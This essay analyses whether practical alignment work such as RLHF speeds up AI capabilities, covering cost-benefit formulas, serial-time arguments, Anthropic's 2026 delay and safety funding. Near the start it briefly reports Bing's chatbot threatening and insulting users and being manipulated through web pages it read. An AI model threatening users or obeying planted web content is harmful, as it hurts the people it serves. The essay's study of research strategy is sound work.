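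They also miss rare bad answers, which can ruin a product. Habryka argued that imitation gives developers less control over these answers than RLHF does. His example was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which threatened and insulted some users. He relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Others answered that Microsoft had probably trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF did not repeat themselves as this one did. The chatbot also read web pages as it answered, which gave users another way to manipulate it. Because this is a single product and its training history is uncertain, it cannot settle whether RLHF gives developers more control.

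### How much sooner the method arrived

Christiano thought language models were never likely to go without reinforcement learning for long. He expected that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and worked at the same company. Apart from Anthropic, whose staff came largely from OpenAI, Habryka knew of no other laboratory focused on capabilities that had built its own version. He argued that competitors had had time to do so, putting the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his point.

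Christiano's account also gives Habryka some support. He recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, and alignment researchers showed them otherwise. But those early years had little commercial effect. The effect on the pace of AI depends on how long after November 2022 another company would have had a comparable chatbot without the early start. That delay might have been years or hardly any time.

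The alignment company Conjecture disputed this whole line of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argues that few researchers work at the cutting edge, so an idea that seems obvious to one of them may go unused for a long time. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason step by step. A small circle of enthusiasts knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and companies then trained models to use it. This is good evidence against assuming that somebody else would soon have found any given method.

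Conjecture's other argument, that small early gains have large effects later because progress is exponential, is weaker. Suppose capability doubles every year and a new method raises it by 5% today. The gap in capability keeps widening, but every later milestone arrives only about 26 days sooner, whether it is one year away or ten. If another group would have found the method in six months, milestones after that date arrive no sooner. The lead in time grows only if the early gain also speeds up later progress, for example by attracting money.

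Christiano thought that if companies had held back from RLHF, some of the delay would have been temporary, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more abruptly once they noticed its progress. Conjecture replied that revealing what existing models can do itself advances capabilities. Neither side had data on how quickly investment catches up after a delay.

A historian could estimate the lead by looking for the first groups that trained language models on human preferences without hiring from OpenAI or building on its papers. OpenAI published so widely that there may well be no such group, in which case the best remaining evidence would be interviews and internal plans from other companies.

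### The investment it attracted

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist and science writer Michael Nielsen makes a broader claim than Habryka's, calling practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist". He writes that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to say terrible things, newspapers would barely mention AI. Nielsen argues that alignment techniques make AI attractive to customers and investors and acceptable to governments. He compares them to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

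Nielsen concludes that most concrete alignment work is capabilities work, but he does not conclude that people should stop doing it. He describes himself as torn, because working on real systems is also the easiest way to make intellectual progress on safety. He is more critical in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where he uses RLHF as his main example and calls alignment "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that companies will pay for because it helps sell their products.

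It is doubtful that reinforcement learning in particular kept ChatGPT from behaving like Tay. OpenAI credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful answers, but it also used a separate filter to block some unsafe content. In the InstructGPT experiments, the model trained only by imitation was the least toxic, possibly because its answers were short or poor. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for a respectful answer.

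Christiano's claim that imitation would have done nearly as well as RLHF is a reply to Habryka, who blames RLHF, but it does little to weaken the argument of Nielsen, who blames the whole family of practical alignment techniques. That family includes teaching a model to imitate helpful, inoffensive answers, which Ouyang and colleagues present as part of their alignment method.

Investment data could test part of this. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half when he saw the figure. But spending after November 2022 also reflects GPT-4, released in March 2023, and plans companies had already made. The total is also uncertain. One commenter thought the major companies would together invest about $50 billion in 2023, in which case $10 billion would be a fifth of their spending.

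Investment figures cannot separate the effect of RLHF from the effects of the chat interface, free access and the newer underlying model, because the public received them all at once. An AI company could measure the effect of RLHF on its own customers by randomly assigning them either a model trained only by imitation or one with reinforcement learning added, using the same starting model and the same budget for human data. The difference in how many users kept using or paid for each model would show the method's commercial value. Investors' reactions are harder to reproduce because the surprise of ChatGPT happened only once.

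## The differential progress argument, premise by premise

Habryka and Christiano disagreed about how much one alignment method had sped up AI. The differential progress argument concerns what researchers should do when their work might have that effect. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) describes the general idea as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make people safer. He traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

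Applied to AI research, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety should advance relative to capabilities.
2. Some research does this more than other research.
3. Researchers should therefore choose projects, and decide what to publish, according to how far the work advances safety relative to capabilities.

Christiano accepts the conclusion, other things being equal. He and his critics disagree about how large the side effects of safety research are, and so about how much useful safety research is worth giving up to avoid them.

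### What counts as relative progress

Suppose that, on an invented scale, capabilities stand at 100 and safety at 10, and a project adds 10 points to capabilities and 2 to safety. The ratio of safety to capabilities rises from 0.10 to about 0.11, but the gap between them widens from 90 points to 98. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", and by that standard the project helps. Someone who worries, as Yudkowsky does, about how far alignment lags behind capabilities would say the project does harm.

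The practical concern is whether methods for controlling a system exist before the system does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) expresses this with a model by Joseph Carlsmith. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most competent people at every cognitive task.) The safety range is the highest level of capability that a developer can handle safely, and the capability frontier is the level the developer has reached. Development is safe only while the safety range is above the frontier. In this model, a better ratio is worth having only if it makes the safety range more likely to stay above the frontier.

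One objection to the first premise is that capability itself can make AI safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that an agent with a better understanding of the world is less likely to cause damage by accident, and one that plans further ahead may avoid steps it cannot undo. They reply that the same abilities also let a system do more harm, and that a knowledgeable, quick-witted agent isn't necessarily honest or kind. Since capability has mixed effects on safety, they advise safety researchers to aim for safety gains that would not come from greater capability alone. Their argument is a good reason to prefer safety work, but it does not show that every gain in capability is harmful.

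Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, adds that reaching AGI sooner could be safer in some situations. If AGI arrives late, there may be a large surplus of computing power that it could suddenly exploit. How strong this point is depends on what causes the delay. A surplus would build up if companies slowed their research but kept buying chips, but not if computing power were limited.

### Christiano's estimate of the cost

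Christiano has proposed a formula for the harm that safety research does by speeding up capabilities, relative to the good it does for safety:

cost ÷ benefit = A × B × C

A is the fraction of AI researchers who work on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). Christiano puts it at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work. B is how much these researchers speed up capabilities, as a fraction of what they would achieve if they worked on capabilities directly. He guesses 10% for researchers who ignore side effects when choosing projects. C is the harm of bringing capabilities forward by a month, divided by the benefit of bringing safety research forward by a month. His value is 10.

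Suppose all the safety researchers work for a month and advance their field by a month. If they had worked on capabilities instead, they would have advanced that field by A months. Their safety work advances capabilities by A × B months, and each of those months does C times as much harm as a month of safety research does good. The harm is therefore A × B × C times the benefit. With Christiano's values, the harm is 1% of the benefit if A is 1%, and 10% if A is 10%.

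The harm equals the benefit when A × B × C is 1. If C is 10, this happens when A is 1% and B is 10, or when A is 10% and B is 1.

| B | Cost as a share of benefit, if A is 1% | Cost as a share of benefit, if A is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Christiano's guess) | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

A value of 1 means that safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as if they were trying to. Christiano thinks many people in the safety community hold roughly this view, and that some put B near 10 for good alignment work. He calls this the most substantive disagreement, and says that if B were 10, side effects would be a major consideration in choosing projects.

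Faster capabilities progress leaves less time for every kind of preparation, not just safety research, so the value of C depends on what else is going on in the world. Christiano's value of 10 implies a guess that safety research makes up about a tenth of the useful preparation. He thought C had once been much lower, because so little else was happening, and expected it to rise as the world responded to AI. By that reasoning, C is probably higher now than when he wrote.

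A has also changed. In the 2026 survey of three machine learning conferences, safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. If we use those shares as a proxy for A and hold B and C constant, the downside rises from 0.3% to 8.3% of the benefit. Each additional researcher in a tiny field advances safety a great deal and capabilities hardly at all, but this advantage shrinks as the field grows.

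Christiano then lowers the estimate. He thinks capabilities research accounts for less than 30% of what brings powerful AI closer, and the rest comes from sources such as more computing power and experience with products. His personal estimate of the harm is therefore nearer 1% of the benefit. He also argues that avoiding side effects would do a lot of damage to safety research. The first work on a topic tends to be the most useful, so abandoning 30% of safety topics would do more damage than cutting work on all of them by 30%. He guesses it would do at least two to four times as much, but four times 30% is more than everything the field produces, so the top of that range cannot hold for a cut this large.

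Some critics of a piece of safety research think it doesn't make AI safer at all. Christiano points out that if they are right, the work would be a waste even if it had no effect on capabilities, so arguing about side effects distracts from the question of whether it makes AI safer. His formula is useful only to people who agree that the research has some benefit.

### A rough value for B from citations

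We can estimate B from citation counts. In the invented example used earlier, capabilities papers cite the average alignment paper 15.2 times and the average capabilities paper 39.2 times (3,724,000 citations to 95,000 papers). If citations measure how much capabilities researchers gain from a paper, B is 15.2 ÷ 39.2, or about 0.39, nearly four times Christiano's guess. Alignment papers make up 5% of the papers in the example, so with C at 10 the harm would be 5% × 0.39 × 10, or about 19% of the benefit.

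The sizes of the two fields almost cancel out in A × B, which is roughly the share of references in capabilities papers that go to alignment research (2% in the example). An analyst could therefore multiply that share by C and skip the other steps.

By the same arithmetic, a very high B looks unlikely for the field as a whole. For B to be 10 in the example, alignment papers would have to receive 34% of the references in capabilities papers while making up only 5% of the literature. A single method could still have a B that high, and people who blame human feedback for the chatbot boom believe that human feedback did.

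One comparison uses real data. Mosbach and colleagues' figures imply that language-technology papers on other subjects cited interpretability papers about two thirds as often as expected from the subfield's size, which would put B for interpretability at roughly 0.65. But many of the citing papers had little to do with frontier capabilities, and much of the interpretability work was not meant to make AI safer.

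Even with real counts for alignment and capabilities, an estimate of this kind would rest on several doubtful assumptions:

- **Citations mean the same thing in both cases.** Suppose a third of capabilities researchers' citations of alignment papers reflect real use, compared with two thirds of their citations of one another. B would fall from 0.39 to 0.19.
- **Each use is worth the same amount.** One method that changes how every company trains its models could outweigh thousands of minor borrowings.
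- **Nobody else would have made the discovery soon.** If alignment researchers tend to work on problems that capabilities researchers would soon have solved, the true B is lower. If their ideas are more unusual, it is higher.
- **Researchers in both fields write equally many papers.** Christiano defines B per researcher. If an alignment researcher writes half as many papers as a capabilities researcher, B is half as large.
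- **The papers are equally old.** Alignment papers are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations, which makes B look too low.
- **The labels are right.** A capabilities paper wrongly labelled as alignment brings its ordinary citations with it, which pushes B towards 1.
- **Published papers carry the effect.** Citations leave out what colleagues tell each other inside a company, and also the money that a safer product attracts.

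These errors are not all in the same direction, so a better count might not move B towards either Christiano's view or his critics'. The assumption about other discoverers is the most damaging because more citation data cannot fix it.

### Whether time is scarcer than effort

Soares rejects the idea of trading some progress in capabilities for more progress in alignment. He occasionally hears researchers defend their work by saying it advances alignment more than capabilities, and he thinks most such work does more harm than good. He thinks the scarce resource is serial time, the years needed for a chain of discoveries in which each depends on the one before.

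Soares illustrates this with a toy model. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, in pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. More realistically, he suggests 1,800 people over ten years, with only a tenth of them doing the job correctly, and only half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces of work that take 25 years each, however many people join in.

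If AGI is 26 years away, a discovery that brings it two years closer leaves 24 years, which is too short for the 25-year pieces. The effort then fails even if the same discovery completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, a trade that would look excellent by a simple count of person-years.

This result depends heavily on the dates. With 40 years to go, losing two would do no harm, and with 20 years to go, the 25-year pieces could not be finished anyway. In Christiano's terms, C would be enormous if AGI were about 25 years away and close to zero otherwise. Nobody knows either date, so a better reading of the model is that each lost year has some chance of leaving too little time to finish the work.

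Soares thinks the serial part is mostly theory. Observing how current models behave is parallel work, because many people can do it at once. Finding the right concepts takes longer. He cites general relativity as something that required one person to rethink a subject over several years, and says that fields often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation replaces them. If alignment needs three such replacements, a rush of talent and money in the final five years will not be enough. He also finds that skilled newcomers to alignment usually start their own directions, so quadrupling the number of researchers does not cut the time to a quarter.

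He is therefore more favourable to theory that might advance capabilities than to experiments with the same side effect, because theory adds to the serial part. He also thinks theorists are more likely to keep a dangerous result to themselves. But he warns that an unusual idea that does speed up AI may do so by years, whereas somebody else would probably have had a mainstream idea within months or a few years.

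Christiano replies that he does not believe alignment research is serial and capabilities research parallel, and that Soares offers no real evidence for this claim. The historical examples suggest that some theoretical work is slow, but they are little evidence of whether alignment needs that kind of work or whether capabilities research needs less of it.

Capabilities research has serial steps. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell points out that parts of a training run must wait for earlier calculations, and that a million AI researchers would be useful only if they could avoid repeating one another's work. Standard economic models instead assume that enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. He calls the true limit on that speed an important and barely studied empirical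 question.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping. Running this experiment on both alignment and capabilities problems would directly test Soares's claim. But it would work best on tasks with a clear score, and Soares expects the bottleneck to be in work without one.

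AI could also shorten the serial steps. Trammell notes that AI researchers may become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and that faster chips speed up steps that extra chips cannot. The 25 years in the toy model might then take much less calendar time, but only after capabilities had advanced a long way, when Soares expects the least time to remain.

### Avoiding side effects altogether

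Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside offer a simpler rule: researchers should work on safety problems where progress affects general capabilities as little as possible. They think the rule is easy to follow because more than a dozen lines of research meet this condition. For example, almost no paper on adversarial robustness has made models more accurate.

They apply the rule by splitting a goal into parts. Making a model truthful means improving its accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (being as confident as it should be) and honesty (reporting what it believes). Accuracy is a general capability, so they would leave it to others and work on calibration and honesty.

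Anomaly detection is an example of why safety research is still necessary when capability and safety rise together. If detection kept improving in line with accuracy, even a perfectly accurate image classifier would score only about 88% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Raising the score further would require methods that improve detection at a given level of accuracy.

The main objection to this rule is that some safety problems cannot be studied without more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many important problems are open now, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the industry to supply better models, since advancing capabilities is "obviously not neglected". Hendrycks and Woodside accept that a safety researcher might have more reason to advance capabilities if safety progress ever became impossible otherwise. The capability-dependence scores support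 their position for now, because most of the safety papers needed no frontier model.

Some developers argue instead that the organisation with the best motives should race to build powerful AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and think even a secure lead might reduce risk less than putting the same resources into safety.

The rule has a different drawback if Christiano's figures are right. When a project's side effects amount to 1% to 10% of its benefit, a researcher who drops it for something half as useful makes safety worse. The rule works well for choosing between projects of similar value, but it is a poor reason to abandon an unusually good one.

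Still, a rule leaves less room for wishful thinking than case-by-case estimates do. A commenter on Soares's argument noted that most of the ways a project could help alignment lie in the future, so researchers can reach whichever conclusion they like about their own work. Conjecture wants a much higher standard of proof for advancing capabilities in the name of alignment. It points out that capabilities work already brings money and prestige, so people will find arguments for it more easily than arguments against it.

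Conjecture also notes that one group can advance capabilities without anyone else's consent. Suppose ten groups independently consider publishing the same harmful advance, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 65%. A group therefore has good reason to ask others before publishing, and to take it seriously when others with the same result have kept quiet.

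Conjecture also warns that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher dismissed them as negligible. This objection is weaker against Christiano, because his formula covers the whole field and so already includes the total. The warning does apply to individual researchers who excuse their work because one person cannot make much difference.

### Who receives an idea

Critch thinks it is a mistake to look for research that is safe in itself, because the effect of an idea depends on who uses it and for what. An AI system that reliably does what its user intends will also help a user who wants to build something dangerous. Tools for seeing inside a model help developers find faults and therefore build the next model faster. He believes advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies immediately use them in products and in their own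 software tools.

If he is right, testing general capability before and after applying a method can miss much of the method's side effect. A method might leave every test score unchanged and still let a company sell a product it would otherwise have held back. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that safety has commercial value, but consider this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They add that the same worry would count against discussing the dangers of AI, since that also attracts attention and investment. ChatGPT is the obvious case against them, although people disagree about how much of its success came from alignment methods.

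The benefits of an alignment method also depend on whether AI developers adopt it. Another commenter on Soares's argument observed that inventing a method does not protect everyone, because other companies and countries will go on building AI and may ignore it. A common and plausible reply is that developers will adopt methods that cost nothing extra and make AI more useful, but those methods are also the most likely to help sell AI products. A method with no commercial value has few side effects of this kind, but it may go unused unless a law requires it or an unusually careful company adopts it.

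Publishing involves the same trade-off. Amodei describes publication as part of Anthropic's strategy, because other companies can adopt a safety technique after reading about it. Soares wants researchers to avoid publishing large advances that are especially likely to bring AGI closer. These positions are compatible if researchers decide what to publish based on how each result is likely to be used. A method for detecting deception protects people only if the companies training the most capable models have it. But a theoretical result that suggests a cheaper way to train models might provide most of its benefit when shared with just a few alignment researchers.

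Critch recommends that researchers think through how particular people and companies will use their work, but he offers no formula for such decisions. In Christiano's formula, following this advice means estimating the benefit and B separately for each audience, so the same paper could be worth sharing privately but harmful to post in public.

### Whether dependence justifies speed

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the link between the two fields. They argue that if alignment research needs more capable models, slowing capabilities would slow alignment too, so little would be lost by going faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct this as one of three supporting arguments for racing to build AGI before rival countries do. One reason given is that researchers need powerful systems to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over. Another is that powerful systems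 could do alignment research themselves.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this overlooks how long researchers have with each generation of models. If development runs twice as fast, better models replace each one in half the time, so researchers have half as long to learn from it. Less safety work is then complete by the time any given level of capability arrives. The total can be written as a sum over levels:

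safety progress by level K = sum, up to K, of (progress per year at each level × years spent at that level)

The reply holds even if alignment research depends strongly on capability. In the invented figures below, researchers learn twice as much per year at each new level.

| Pace of development | Level 1 (1 unit a year) | Level 2 (2 units a year) | Level 3 (4 units a year) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
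| One year at each level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Half a year at each level | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Half a year, half a year, then two years | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 9.5 |

Doubling the pace halves the total. However, the last row takes the same three years as the first and achieves more, because it spends less time at the levels where researchers learn least. If something outside the developer's control fixes the total time, such as a rival's progress, dependence is a reason to move quickly early on and slowly later. Amodei expressed a similar view in 2026, that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 but makes a great deal of sense now.

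Such a plan works only if developers slow down. Soares imagines a capabilities researcher who promises to pause at the brink, and he doubts there would be much time left by then. Several groups would probably reach that point at about the same time, most of the key ideas would already have been published or stolen, and excited people would persuade themselves that it was fine to continue. A developer that hurried through the early levels and then could not stop would end up in the second row.

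Much safety research is also less useful if developers cannot hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts and audits of a model's objectives help a developer judge when to stop. A developer under too much competitive pressure to stop gains little from knowing that it should. Control methods also depend on the ability to stop, because they work only up to a certain level of capability. Racing therefore reduces the value of existing safety work as well as the time for doing more.

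Some precautions hardly depend on better models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's examples are keeping AGI away from malicious users and reaching an agreement between the United States and China that removes the incentive for a preventive war. AI might help with negotiations, but legislation and public debate take time, and a race also encourages secrecy. This part of their argument would hold even if alignment research advanced as fast as capabilities research.

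The argument about time is sound for work that takes a steady effort at each capability level. It is weaker for gains that arrive with the model. If a new model can immediately grade answers better than the old one, safety researchers get that benefit whether they have the model for a year or a month, so faster progress does not change the size of this gain.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

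Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks and its 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research show what differential progress might look like inside a company. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to projects that include alignment.

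In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison measures how far the delay sets Anthropic back in the race. The delay could postpone dangerous AI by much less, since other companies and most of Anthropic's own research continue.

Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's estimates, which are medians from a model of how AI speeds up its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It also examines the longer wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

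| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
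| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force the whole time AI is accelerating its own development, but Anthropic has so far adopted it only as an experiment. Lifland assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. He describes the uncertainty as high. Both sets of estimates come from one model, so their agreement does not confirm either.

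A wait delays superintelligence by more than its own length, presumably because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay isn't even longer because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. Their figure of 126 days is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

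The change in staffing may therefore do more for differential progress than the delay in training. If 100 people spend only the six weeks on alignment, they add about 12 person-years of work to alignment and take the same amount away from capabilities. Christiano's formula leaves out the loss to capabilities because it counts only what safety researchers do. Soares would be less impressed, since 12 person-years spread over 100 newcomers is parallel work, and a delay of two or three days adds very little serial time.

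The delay's effect also depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would probably provoke a whistleblower. Anthropic could answer the question by publishing how much computing power and staff time it devoted to capabilities research before, during and after the delay.

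## What the measurements mean for separate safety funding

Governments and philanthropists pay for much of the alignment research done outside AI companies, often with money reserved for safety. The case for reserving it has three premises:

1. AI companies spend too little on safety research when left to themselves.
2. General funding for AI does not produce enough safety research as a by-product.
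3. Extra money for safety research leads to extra safety research.

Comparisons of private and social returns help test the first premise. For the second, it helps to know how many safety papers come from people without safety funding, and how much safety improves as models become more capable. Testing the third requires finding out what similar researchers do when they don't get the funding. Counting citations between the fields cannot settle any of these questions.

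### Whether companies spend too little

Lucking and colleagues estimate that corporate research has a social return of 58% and a private return of 14%, which suggests that companies do too little research of most kinds. That includes capabilities research, so the gap is a reason to subsidise both capabilities and safety research. It is a reason to fund safety in particular only if companies capture a smaller share of the benefits from safety research than from capabilities research.

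If someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim bears much of the harm and the developer little of it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. A developer that delays a release for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the market probably supplies too little exploratory safety research, because the research has high initial costs and others can use the results. It calls public grants essential, but suggests that compulsory insurance might also help, because insurers or AI companies that pooled their risks would have a reason to fund research jointly.

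These are mostly arguments from economic theory. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

Tsoy (2026) has since modelled this problem mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the model, one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The supplier pays for safety training that benefits every firm, then bargains with each over its fee, and each firm can add its own safety training. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and an advantage over its rivals, so competition generally pushes the firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because its fees recover only part of the value its safety work creates.

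This supports the first premise for companies that build frontier models, but only for a limited class of harms. Accidents in Tsoy's model cost firms money through fines or lost reputation, and the model excludes catastrophic risks. Companies have even less reason to prevent harms that cost them nothing. The model also uses no data on actual spending, so it cannot show how large the shortfall is.

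### Why dependence does not defeat the case

Even if alignment research takes most of its methods from general machine learning, that doesn't mean funding general machine learning is the best way to help it. How much a field uses something is a poor guide to whether it needs more of it. For example, a hospital uses a lot of electricity, but if it is short of nurses, it would gain little from a second power station.

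An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the world spends $95 billion a year on capabilities research and $5 billion on safety research, and that:

safety progress = (capabilities spending)^0.6 × (safety spending)^0.4

With these exponents, 1% more capabilities spending raises safety progress by about 0.6%, and 1% more safety spending raises it by about 0.4%. Safety progress therefore depends more on capabilities research than on safety research. But an extra $50 million adds about 13 times as much safety progress when it goes to safety, because the safety budget is much smaller. The money would raise safety spending by 1% and safety progress by 0.4%, whereas it would raise capabilities spending by only 0.05% and safety progress by 0.03%.

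The two options would be equally good only if the exponent for capabilities were 0.95, which is capabilities' share of total spending. If the exponent is lower, money reserved for safety does more good. The case for separate funding can therefore be strong even with a citation share of 60% or 80%, though the exponent may differ from the citation share.

The formula fails where safety researchers can do nothing until a better model exists. That seems uncommon, since only 2.7% of the safety papers scored for capability dependence needed a frontier model. However, the scores leave out projects that nobody could start.

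### What general funding already supplies

Some safety gains are a by-product of capabilities progress. Ren and colleagues, for example, found that scores on some safety benchmarks rose closely with capability. Other safety problems need separate work, but researchers might be able to do it with ordinary research money.

British budgets give a rough idea of how much safety research might receive from general AI funding. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026–2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. If safety received 2% of this, matching ETO's estimate of its share of AI articles, it would get £32 million. At 8.3%, its share of the papers accepted in 2026 at two leading machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, it would get £133 million. Over the same four years, the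 government plans to give the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and researches their risks, £240 million for research and development. Safety's share of papers may differ from its share of spending, and part of the institute's money pays for testing, but the institute's reserved budget is clearly large by comparison.

The strongest evidence against the second premise comes from the July 2026 conference survey. Its compilers searched the full text of the safety papers for names on their own list of safety organisations, programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. They found a link to a listed organisation, programme or funder in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. Papers without a detected link rose from 4 to 804, so most safety papers at these conferences now seem to come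 from people whom the listed organisations neither employ nor fund.

#### Two readings of the falling share

Reserved funding may have drawn these outsiders in. It paid for early papers, fellowships and new organisations when few people worked on safety, and other researchers may have followed once the topic became respectable. But many researchers might have turned to safety even without philanthropic funding, because ChatGPT gave universities a widely used product with obvious faults to study.

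The share would fall in either case. It would also fall if safety funders remained as productive but everyone else's output grew faster, and the number of papers with a detected link did increase thirtyfold. The starting share is also sensitive to a few papers. If two of the five linked papers from 2019 had lacked a tracked organisation or funder, that year's share would have been 33% instead of 56%.

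The list of tracked organisations includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a paper linked to one of them may not have had funding reserved for safety. The search covered only first-page affiliations and the start of the acknowledgments, so the compilers call their count a lower bound. Some of the 804 papers probably had safety funding that the search missed.

Counts of individual funders bear more directly on separate safety funding. The survey found Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, in the acknowledgments of 120 papers from 2019 to 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund came next with 10, and the Future of Life Institute had 8. Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are only about 5% of the total, but this understates its role. It also funds organisations that train and employ researchers, whose papers may name only the organisation.

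Matched controls could help separate the two readings. An analyst could take the first safety papers by researchers with no safety funding and check whether they cite funded work more than similar papers on neighbouring topics do. A better test would track unfunded papers on a narrow subject after a funder's call for proposals. If they increased faster than unfunded papers on comparable subjects without a call, the money would probably have drawn people in.

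The survey gives funders good reason to care less about the number of papers. Its compilers recommend improving the quality and relevance of existing research rather than only adding more of it. Funders could look for subjects that outsiders neglect, such as control, which had nine papers in the whole survey. They would still need to check work published elsewhere before concluding that a subject was short of researchers.

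### Current budgets

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding more than doubled in 2025 and are on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Not all of this money pays for research. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the technical safety team made grants of more than $150 million in 2025, which would be a little under half of that year's total.

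The largest British public programme is the AI Security Institute. DSIT (2025), the government department for science and technology, set out its research and development budget to 2030. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million in October 2026, without specifying the period it covers.

The UK AI Security Institute also launched the Alignment Project, a fund with money from governments, companies and philanthropists. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the fund has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a smaller fund set up by leading AI developers and philanthropists.

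| Programme | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | 2024 |
| | $351 million | 2025 |
| | Over $1 billion (expected) | 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute: research and development | £66 million | 2025/26 |
| | £60 million a year (planned) | 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| | Additional £120 million | Not stated |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | First round |
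| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Since late 2023 |

These amounts should not be added together, because they cover different periods and activities. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates funding from a wider set of funders, most of them philanthropic. Its estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. The 2026 total includes $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. It counts some money twice because funders give to one another, and the Longview figure is double an estimate for the first half of the year.

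AI companies supply some of the reserved money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company wants to support independent research and conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside frontier companies. Much larger sums may follow. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

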